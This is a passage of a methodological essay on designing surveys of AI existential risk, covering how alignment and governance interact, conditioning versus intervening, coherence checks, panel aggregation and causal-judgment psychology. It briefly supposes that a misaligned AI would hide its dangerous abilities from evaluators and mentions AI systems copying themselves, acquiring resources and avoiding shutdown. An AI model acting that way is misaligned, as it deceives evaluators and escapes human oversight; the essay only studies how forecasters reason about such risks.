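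The definition of existential catastrophe can also change the estimate in the "governance only" cell. "AGI Predictions" used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If humanity needs advanced AI to reach that potential, a government that prevents anyone from ever building it might cause an existential catastrophe. One of Bensinger's respondents considered this possibility and answered 50% to the second question, partly because it seemed to include futures without advanced AI. On a narrower reading, the respondent gave about 15%.

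The next table shows how these choices could change one hypothetical forecaster's answers. The forecaster thinks misaligned AI would have a 30% chance of taking over under bad governance and a 5% chance under good governance, and that a takeover would have a 40% chance of killing everyone. If AI is aligned but governance is bad, the forecaster puts the chance that somebody seizes permanent power at 33%, the top of the range calculated above.

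| What counts as a catastrophe | Neither | Alignment only | Governance only | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 12% | 2% | 2% | 1% | +9 points |
| Extinction, or permanent rule by AI or a small group | 30% | 33% | 5% | 3% | −5 points |
| Either of these, or never building advanced AI | 30% | 33% | 30% | 3% | −30 points |

If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the forecaster seems to believe that either factor suffices. If dictatorship counts too, solving alignment without improving governance slightly raises the risk, while good governance removes most of it with or without alignment. That is closer to governance being the necessary factor. Both factors appear necessary only in the last row, where the forecaster adds a 25% chance that a government with unaligned AI would halt development forever. The forecaster's expectations about the world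 are the same in all three rows.

A wider definition has this effect only if the forecaster thinks the added outcomes are fairly likely. If the forecaster gave a seizure of power a 3% chance, the bottom of the range, the contrast in the second row would stay above +20 points.

The result also depends on whether someone needs aligned AI to become a dictator. The table assumes that misaligned systems would not obey a would-be dictator, so the "neither" cell includes no human dictatorships. But systems that are misaligned in some ways might still be obedient enough to help with a coup. If people could seize power as easily as with aligned AI in the 70% of cases where such systems don't take over, the risk with neither factor would be 53%. The contrast would then be +18 points in the second row and −7 in the last row.

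## Do the answers reveal a mental model or the way the question was put?

The rule a forecaster appears to use can change with the definitions of "catastrophe" and "adequate". Suppose a survey's designers call alignment or governance adequate if it is strong enough to prevent a catastrophe on its own. The risk is then zero unless both are inadequate, so everyone who understands the question will answer as though either factor suffices, whatever they believe about how alignment and governance combine.

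Few designers would openly define solved alignment as alignment that prevents catastrophe, but milder wordings invite the same reading. If a question says that researchers have solved alignment "well enough for the systems that companies are building", a forecaster may take "well enough" to mean well enough to prevent catastrophe, and conclude that alignment wasn't solved in any world that ended in one.

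Designers can avoid this by defining each factor with criteria that people could check before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did so in its question about aligned AGI, using test results and safety researchers' confidence as criteria. A forecaster can accept that a system meets those criteria and still expect it to turn against people.

Criteria like these also make forecasters guess how the judges will apply them. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, participants estimated the chance that METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Ash, a skeptic, could imagine the conditions "being met but in an underwhelming way". Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to announce such a finding. Blake would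 have given a far lower probability if the question had been about systems doing these things unprompted in the real world.

Even an overall estimate may contain a hidden condition. McCaslin and colleagues warn interviewers that experts asked for their overall risk estimate often estimate the risk if nobody did anything from now on, which is closer to an estimate for the "neither" cell.

### Learning that governance is strong, or making it strong

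Learning that governance is adequate can make a forecaster more worried about AI, since governments may have acted because AI looked frightening. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be mild or dangerous, and that governance has a 20% chance of becoming adequate if AI is mild and a 60% chance if it is dangerous. The table shows the forecaster's other beliefs and the answers that follow from them.

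| Governance | Risk if AI is mild | Risk if AI is dangerous | Risk on learning that governance is in this state | Risk if someone put it in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 2% | 40% | 14.7% | 21.0% |
| Adequate | 1% | 20% | 15.3% | 10.5% |

Adequate governance halves the risk in both kinds of world. The forecaster's conditional answers still make it look useless, because learning that governance is adequate raises the chance that AI is dangerous from 50% to 75%. Statisticians distinguish *conditioning* on a fact, which means learning that it is true, from *intervening*, which means making it true. A funder deciding whether to pay for better governance needs to know the effect of intervening.

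FRI's conditional forecasts don't show which events the experts thought would cause extinction. McCaslin and colleagues didn't restrict their experts to causes, and the interviewers didn't ask which of the warning signs were causes. This is a reasonable choice for people who want warning signs, since an event can help predict extinction without causing it, but it makes the answers hard to read as beliefs about what would make the world safer.

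Ume, a concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, would have lowered their risk estimate from 60% to 3% if METR had found the dangerous abilities. Ume doubted that anyone would openly run such a test on a system that might be misaligned, and thought a misaligned system would be foolish to reveal its abilities. A positive result would therefore most likely come from an aligned system showing its abilities on request. Ume's lower estimate presumably didn't reflect a belief that the abilities themselves would make anyone safer.

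People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. All 22 participants considered a scenario in which world output, in some year by 2070, exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. Ten thought this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no difference. Vincent took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, and put the risk at 60% with it and 14% without it. Stella put the risk at 1% with the growth and 20% without it, having noticed that the detailed definition excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth of this kind would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

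To get closer to an intervention, designers could attribute good governance to a cause that gives no information about AI. For example, they could ask forecasters to imagine that bad weather on election day decides a close race and brings in a government willing to sign a treaty. They would also have to say what stays the same. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001) explain that whether to hold a third factor fixed depends on its causal role. Public alarm after an accident is a possible cause of good governance, so forecasters should hold it fixed. Slower AI progress may be an effect of good governance, so holding it fixed would remove part of the benefit. In three experiments, Waldmann and Hagmayer found that people judged the same data differently depending on the causal roles they assumed.

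The link between alignment and governance causes a smaller distortion of the same kind. Hypothetical forecaster A thinks the two tend to go together, so hearing that alignment is adequate makes A more hopeful about governance. This is partly why A's two answers about alignment alone are 30.4 points apart. If somebody solved alignment without changing the chance of good governance, A's cell estimates would imply a gap of 27.3 points. Specifying both factors removes this distortion, but not the influence of anything else forecasters infer about the world.

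### When solving alignment makes companies bolder

Technical progress can also change how carefully developers work, much as better brakes may tempt people to drive faster. Any such change is an effect of solving alignment, so it belongs in the answer even when the question is about an intervention.

Suppose each release of a powerful AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if alignment is inadequate and a 0.5% chance if it is adequate. Companies make ten releases if governance is inadequate and five if it is adequate. The second row of the table shows what happens if companies that trust their alignment methods and face no limits make 60 releases instead of ten.

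| Companies' reaction to solved alignment | Neither | Alignment only | Governance only | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 4.9% | 22.6% | 2.5% | +15 points |
| Six times as many releases if governance is inadequate | 40.1% | 26.0% | 22.6% | 2.5% | −6 points |

Two forecasters could agree on how safe each release would be and still differ on the sign of the contrast if only one considered how companies would respond. A survey should tell forecasters whether the companies know that alignment is adequate, and ask them to include any change they expect in the companies' behavior.

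### Answers that cannot all be true

For each possible event in the adversarial collaboration, participants gave the overall risk, the probability of the event and the risk if the event happened. If their answers are consistent, the overall risk is at least the probability of the event multiplied by the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks Alice has a 10% chance of getting out of a meeting by 5:30 and, if she does, a 50% chance of leaving work on time. Her overall chance of leaving on time must then be at least 5%, so this person can't consistently put it at 1%.

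The researchers checked 647 such sets of forecasts and asked people to revise the impossible ones. They then dropped 13 sets, or 2% of the total. Six remained impossible or unrevised, and seven implied that the risk without the event was exactly 0% or 100%, which the researchers took to be mistakes.

The 2% remained after the requests for revision, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't say how many sets failed at first. In a separate study, McCaslin and colleagues say forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers. Their survey software prompted people once to revise an impossible set, and the researchers followed up on any that were still impossible at the end.

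The check is also much stricter for skeptics, because a very low overall estimate is hard to reconcile with a high risk after any fairly likely event. It can detect that a skeptic hasn't thought about the question, but it would rarely detect this in a concerned forecaster.

Mistakes would be even harder to detect in a four-cell survey, because any four risks are consistent with one another. Only a comparison with the overall estimate could reveal a mistake, and correcting it can create a new pattern. Suppose A first estimates the overall risk at 10% and then fills in the four cells, which imply 23.15%. The table shows three ways to resolve the conflict without changing the probabilities of the cells.

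| What A changes | Neither | Alignment only | Governance only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall estimate | 45% | 10% | 15% | 2% | +22 points |
| All four risks, in proportion | 19.4% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 0.9% | +9.5 points |
| Only the risk with neither factor | 12.1% | 10% | 15% | 2% | −11 points |

In the last row, A appears to think both factors are needed, but only because A lowered the largest number until the total came out right. Researchers should therefore keep both the first and final answers, and ask people which number they changed and why.

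Dividing the survey among specialists would create another problem. Suppose alignment researchers give alignment a 45% chance of being adequate, with a 6% risk of catastrophe if it is and 37% if it isn't. Governance researchers give governance a 35% chance of being adequate, with a 3% risk if it is and 12% if it isn't. Each set of answers is coherent, but the first implies an overall risk of 23% and the second 9%, so no four-cell table fits both. Kotawala (2026) proves a general version of this for systems that combine parts from different forecasters into a joint forecast. Coherent parts are certain to form a coherent whole only if the answers given for one part never affect which answers are allowed for another.

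### A table that nobody believes

A panel split evenly between the two pure rules produces the same additive table as one forecaster who can't decide between them. If "high" again means 60% and "low" means 2%, the panel's ordinary average is 31% in each one-factor cell and the contrast is zero, although no member thinks the factors are additive.

Other ways of averaging produce different combined forecasts, which also may not match any real forecaster's views. McCaslin and colleagues mostly report ordinary averages, but for the superforecasters' probabilities of later events they use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives small probabilities more influence than an ordinary average does.

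| Panel | Method | Risk with one factor | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five for each rule | Ordinary average | 31% | 0 |
| Five for each rule | Geometric mean of odds | 14.9% | +32 points |
| Six for "either suffices", five for "both needed" | Median | 2% | +58 points |
| Five for "either suffices", six for "both needed" | Median | 60% | −58 points |

Readers need to see each person's contrast, because a summary of the panel can mislead. If the summary is a median, one person's change of mind can reverse the result. Calculating each person's contrast and then averaging can hide disagreement, since five contrasts of +58 and five of −58 average to zero.

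Real forecasters disagree this sharply about some questions. Vincent's and Stella's answers average to a risk of about 31% with very fast growth and 17% without it. An analyst would conclude from these averages that growth is moderately bad news, although Vincent thinks it is terrible and Stella thinks it is very good.

### How people combine two causes

To identify the rules people use to combine information, the psychologist Norman Anderson showed them every combination of two factors and plotted their judgments. If people add the factors, the lines on the graph are parallel, because changing one factor has the same effect whatever the other is, but if they multiply, the lines spread apart. A four-cell survey is the smallest version of this test, and the interaction contrast measures how far the two lines are from parallel.

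*Combining Versus Analyzing Multiple Causes* (Waldmann, 2007) recounts an inconsistency that Anderson and Butzin found with the method in 1974. People predict someone's performance by multiplying ability and motivation. To be consistent, they should divide performance by ability to work out motivation, but they subtract instead. The rule people use depends on which quantity they have to estimate.

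Waldmann tested this by asking students in Frankfurt about imaginary drugs. In one experiment, the students learned that a blue fluid raised animals' heart rate to +3 on a scale and a yellow one raised it to +7, and then predicted the effect of drinking a mixture of the two. Some students read that the heart rate depended on the drug's strength, and others read that it depended on the drug's taste. Strengths normally add up, whereas a mixture should taste somewhere between its ingredients.

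In a second experiment, other students learned that one fluid had an effect of +3 and that mixing it with a second fluid had an effect of +5, and they had to work out the second fluid's effect. They then predicted the effect of mixing the +3 fluid with a third fluid, which had an effect of +9 by itself.

| Task | Answer by adding | Answer by equal averaging | Mean answer, strength | Mean answer, taste |
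|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the mixture of +3 and +7 | 10 | 5 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Work out the second fluid, if the first is +3 and the mixture +5 | 2 | 7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Predict the mixture of +3 and +9 | 12 | 6 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

Changing one word in the story was enough to change the rule students used, and so was changing the type of task. Most students added when they worked backwards from a mixture, even in the taste condition, and a significant number of them then switched rules for the next task. In another experiment, where the heart rate depended on how much animals liked colored shapes, most students averaged when they predicted a combination, but about 90% added when they worked backwards. This time, only 17% of those who had started by adding switched to averaging when they later had to predict a combination.

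Waldmann repeated the comparison with an unmarked line in place of numbers, because the students might have found the arithmetic of averaging too hard to reverse. The difference between the tasks shrank somewhat but didn't disappear.

Two surveys about AI could differ in the same way. In one, forecasters estimate the risk with each factor alone and then with both. In the other, they start from the total risk and say how much of it is due to bad governance. Forecasters who have no firm view about how the factors combine might use different rules in the two surveys. The earlier questions might also influence their answers to the later ones.

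Averaging is a particular concern because it can look like a belief about AI. Someone who treats alignment as good news and bad governance as bad news, and settles on a number in between, will produce a table with a contrast near zero. Waldmann notes that adding and averaging are indistinguishable if people always see both causes together, so the survey also needs a question that mentions only one factor. The risk given adequate alignment must lie between the risks in the two cells where alignment is adequate. A forecaster who says 5% when told only that alignment is adequate, then 10% when told that governance is too, is probably averaging, because the second piece of good news has weakened the effect of the first.

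### Do people assume that causes act alone?

Many theories of causal learning assume that people treat causes as independent unless something suggests otherwise. Waldmann describes a study in which children decided which blocks were "blickets" by watching whether each one set off a machine. Their choices fit the assumption that any blicket can set off the machine by itself and that blickets don't affect one another.

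If one cause produces an effect 30% of the time and an independent cause produces it 20% of the time, the two together produce it 44% of the time, not 50%, because sometimes both would have produced it. Psychologists call this calculation the noisy-OR rule. Vadillo, Ortega-Castro and colleagues (2014) report in *Two heads are better than one, but how much?* that people do not always combine causes as the normative rules require.

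In a theory by Patricia Cheng, which Waldmann (2008), in *Causal learning in rats and humans*, summarizes, people start with assumptions about how causes *produce* or *prevent* effects. This distinction could matter a great deal for a survey about AI. Suppose forecasters think that the risk is 31% if only one factor is adequate, and that the factors work independently:

- **The survey describes failures.** Forecasters start from a world where both factors are adequate and the risk is 2%. Each failure alone raises it to 31%. If the two failures are independent causes of catastrophe, both together raise it to 51%, and the contrast is −9 points.
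- **The survey describes successes.** Forecasters start from a world where neither factor is adequate and the risk is 60%. Each success alone lowers it to 31%. If the two successes independently prevent catastrophes, both together lower it to 16%, and the contrast is +14 points.

So the assumption that the factors work independently could make the same people seem to lean toward "both needed" in one survey and "either suffices" in the other. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI forecasters, though it would be easy to randomly assign half of them to each wording.

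### What carries over to experts and extinction

Waldmann's experiments may not tell us much about AI researchers. The subjects were students guessing the effects of colored fluids, and they had no reason to care about the answer and no theory of how the fluids worked, while many AI researchers have argued about catastrophe for years. The experiments also used heart rates rather than probabilities, so they can't show which rule a forecaster will use.

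Knowledge makes people more consistent. Adults can estimate the temperature of a mixture from the two glasses of water that went into it, or of one glass from the mixture and the other glass, because they would notice a silly answer. If one glass is at 20°C and the mixture is at 26°C, nobody subtracts and concludes that the other glass was at 6°C. But this correction comes from experience with water, and nobody has experience of worlds with and without adequate alignment.

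*Information integration in multiple cue judgment* gives a further reason to expect additive answers. It argues, with support from three experiments, that people who deliberately combine several pieces of information are largely limited to adding them, and that they handle more complicated relationships by remembering similar past cases. A doctor may have seen enough patients to know that two symptoms together mean something that neither means alone, but no forecaster can remember an AI catastrophe. A contrast near zero is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster believes the factors are additive. A large contrast in either direction is more informative, unless the wording produced it.

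Forecasters may also have no single rule. Cheng and Novick (1992) cite research in which people judging causes from two-by-two tables used many different rules of thumb, depending on the task. One pair of researchers concluded that looking for *the* rule people use would be futile.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that forecasters have no comparable past events or tested theory from which to calculate the risk, and that their success on other questions can't show how good they are at this one. It illustrates the second point with two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never answers below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

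The purpose of a four-cell survey is to find out what people believe, and they can hold a definite belief about how two protections combine even if their numbers are far off. But a habit of never going below 1% would distort the pattern too. Someone who really thinks the risks are 5% with neither factor, 0.5% with one and 0.05% with both would answer 5%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The second protection would appear worthless, although the forecaster thinks it divides the risk by ten. (Software can do the same. One of the skeptics, Blake, noticed that the study's website had rounded a forecast of 1.5% up to 2%.)

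If forecasters have no settled beliefs and make up numbers on the spot, the pattern in their answers won't mean much. Some of FRI's results point that way. In the first, hurried round, none of the superforecasters who answered thought news about AI revenue growth would be informative about extinction. Two months later, the same question ranked second in the group's ratings of the seven questions that covered events up to 2030. The question about pathogens fell from 7.8% to 1.4% on FRI's measure of informativeness. FRI had only partly written that question in the first round, so the fall may reflect the new wording, the extra time or a change of mind.

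### A better survey

A survey designed to deal with these problems would define three levels of each factor without mentioning the outcome. Here is one possible version, for the year when an AI system can first do nearly all the intellectual work of top human experts:

| Level | Alignment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Tests keep finding that leading systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and no known method fixes this | Companies decide for themselves what to build, and no government can stop them in time |
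| Partial | Known methods work on current systems, but most independent researchers doubt they will work on more capable ones | The governments where the leading companies are based can stop them and enforce safety rules, but rivals elsewhere can carry on |
| Adequate | The most capable systems pass the best tests, and the median independent researcher is at least 75% confident that they aren't pretending | The countries that hold nearly all advanced chips inspect one another's data centers, enforce safety rules and can halt any large project |

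Each forecaster would estimate the risk of catastrophe by a fixed date in each of the nine cells, using one definition of catastrophe. They would also give the probability of each cell and of a tenth outcome, that nobody builds powerful AI by that date, with the ten probabilities adding up to 100%. The tenth outcome prevents forecasters from treating "inadequate alignment" as a world without powerful AI. Asking for joint probabilities means they don't have to assume that alignment and governance are independent.

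The researchers would randomly assign half the forecasters to a version describing failures and half to one describing successes, and vary the order of the cells. They would let forecasters enter very small probabilities without rounding. After the main table, they would ask about the four corner cells again as an intervention, in which an accident unrelated to AI determines the state of governance and a lucky discovery determines the state of alignment. A few questions that mention only one factor would help detect averaging.

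Forecasters would write a sentence or two about each corner cell, explaining what would cause or prevent the catastrophe. Without such explanations, nobody would have known that Stella's answer about economic growth depended on a detail in the definition. The researchers would then publish each forecaster's table and reasons under an alias.

At 20 minutes per question, as in FRI's longer survey, estimating the nine risks alone would take three hours. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were willing to give interviews but much less willing to estimate probabilities. Busy experts could fill in only the four corners and the middle cell, which would still be enough to distinguish combined effort from separate thresholds.

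About two months later, everyone would fill in the table again without seeing their earlier answers. In its survey of sixteen combinations, FRI did show forecasters their previous estimates, which makes it easier to be consistent but harder to tell whether a belief is stable. Repeating the exercise is more important for the contrast than for a single forecast, because the contrast combines the errors in four answers. If each answer varies independently between sittings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the contrast varies with a standard deviation of 10. A contrast of +8 from one sitting could then easily be due to chance, while A's +22 probably would not be, especially if it came out about the same the second time.
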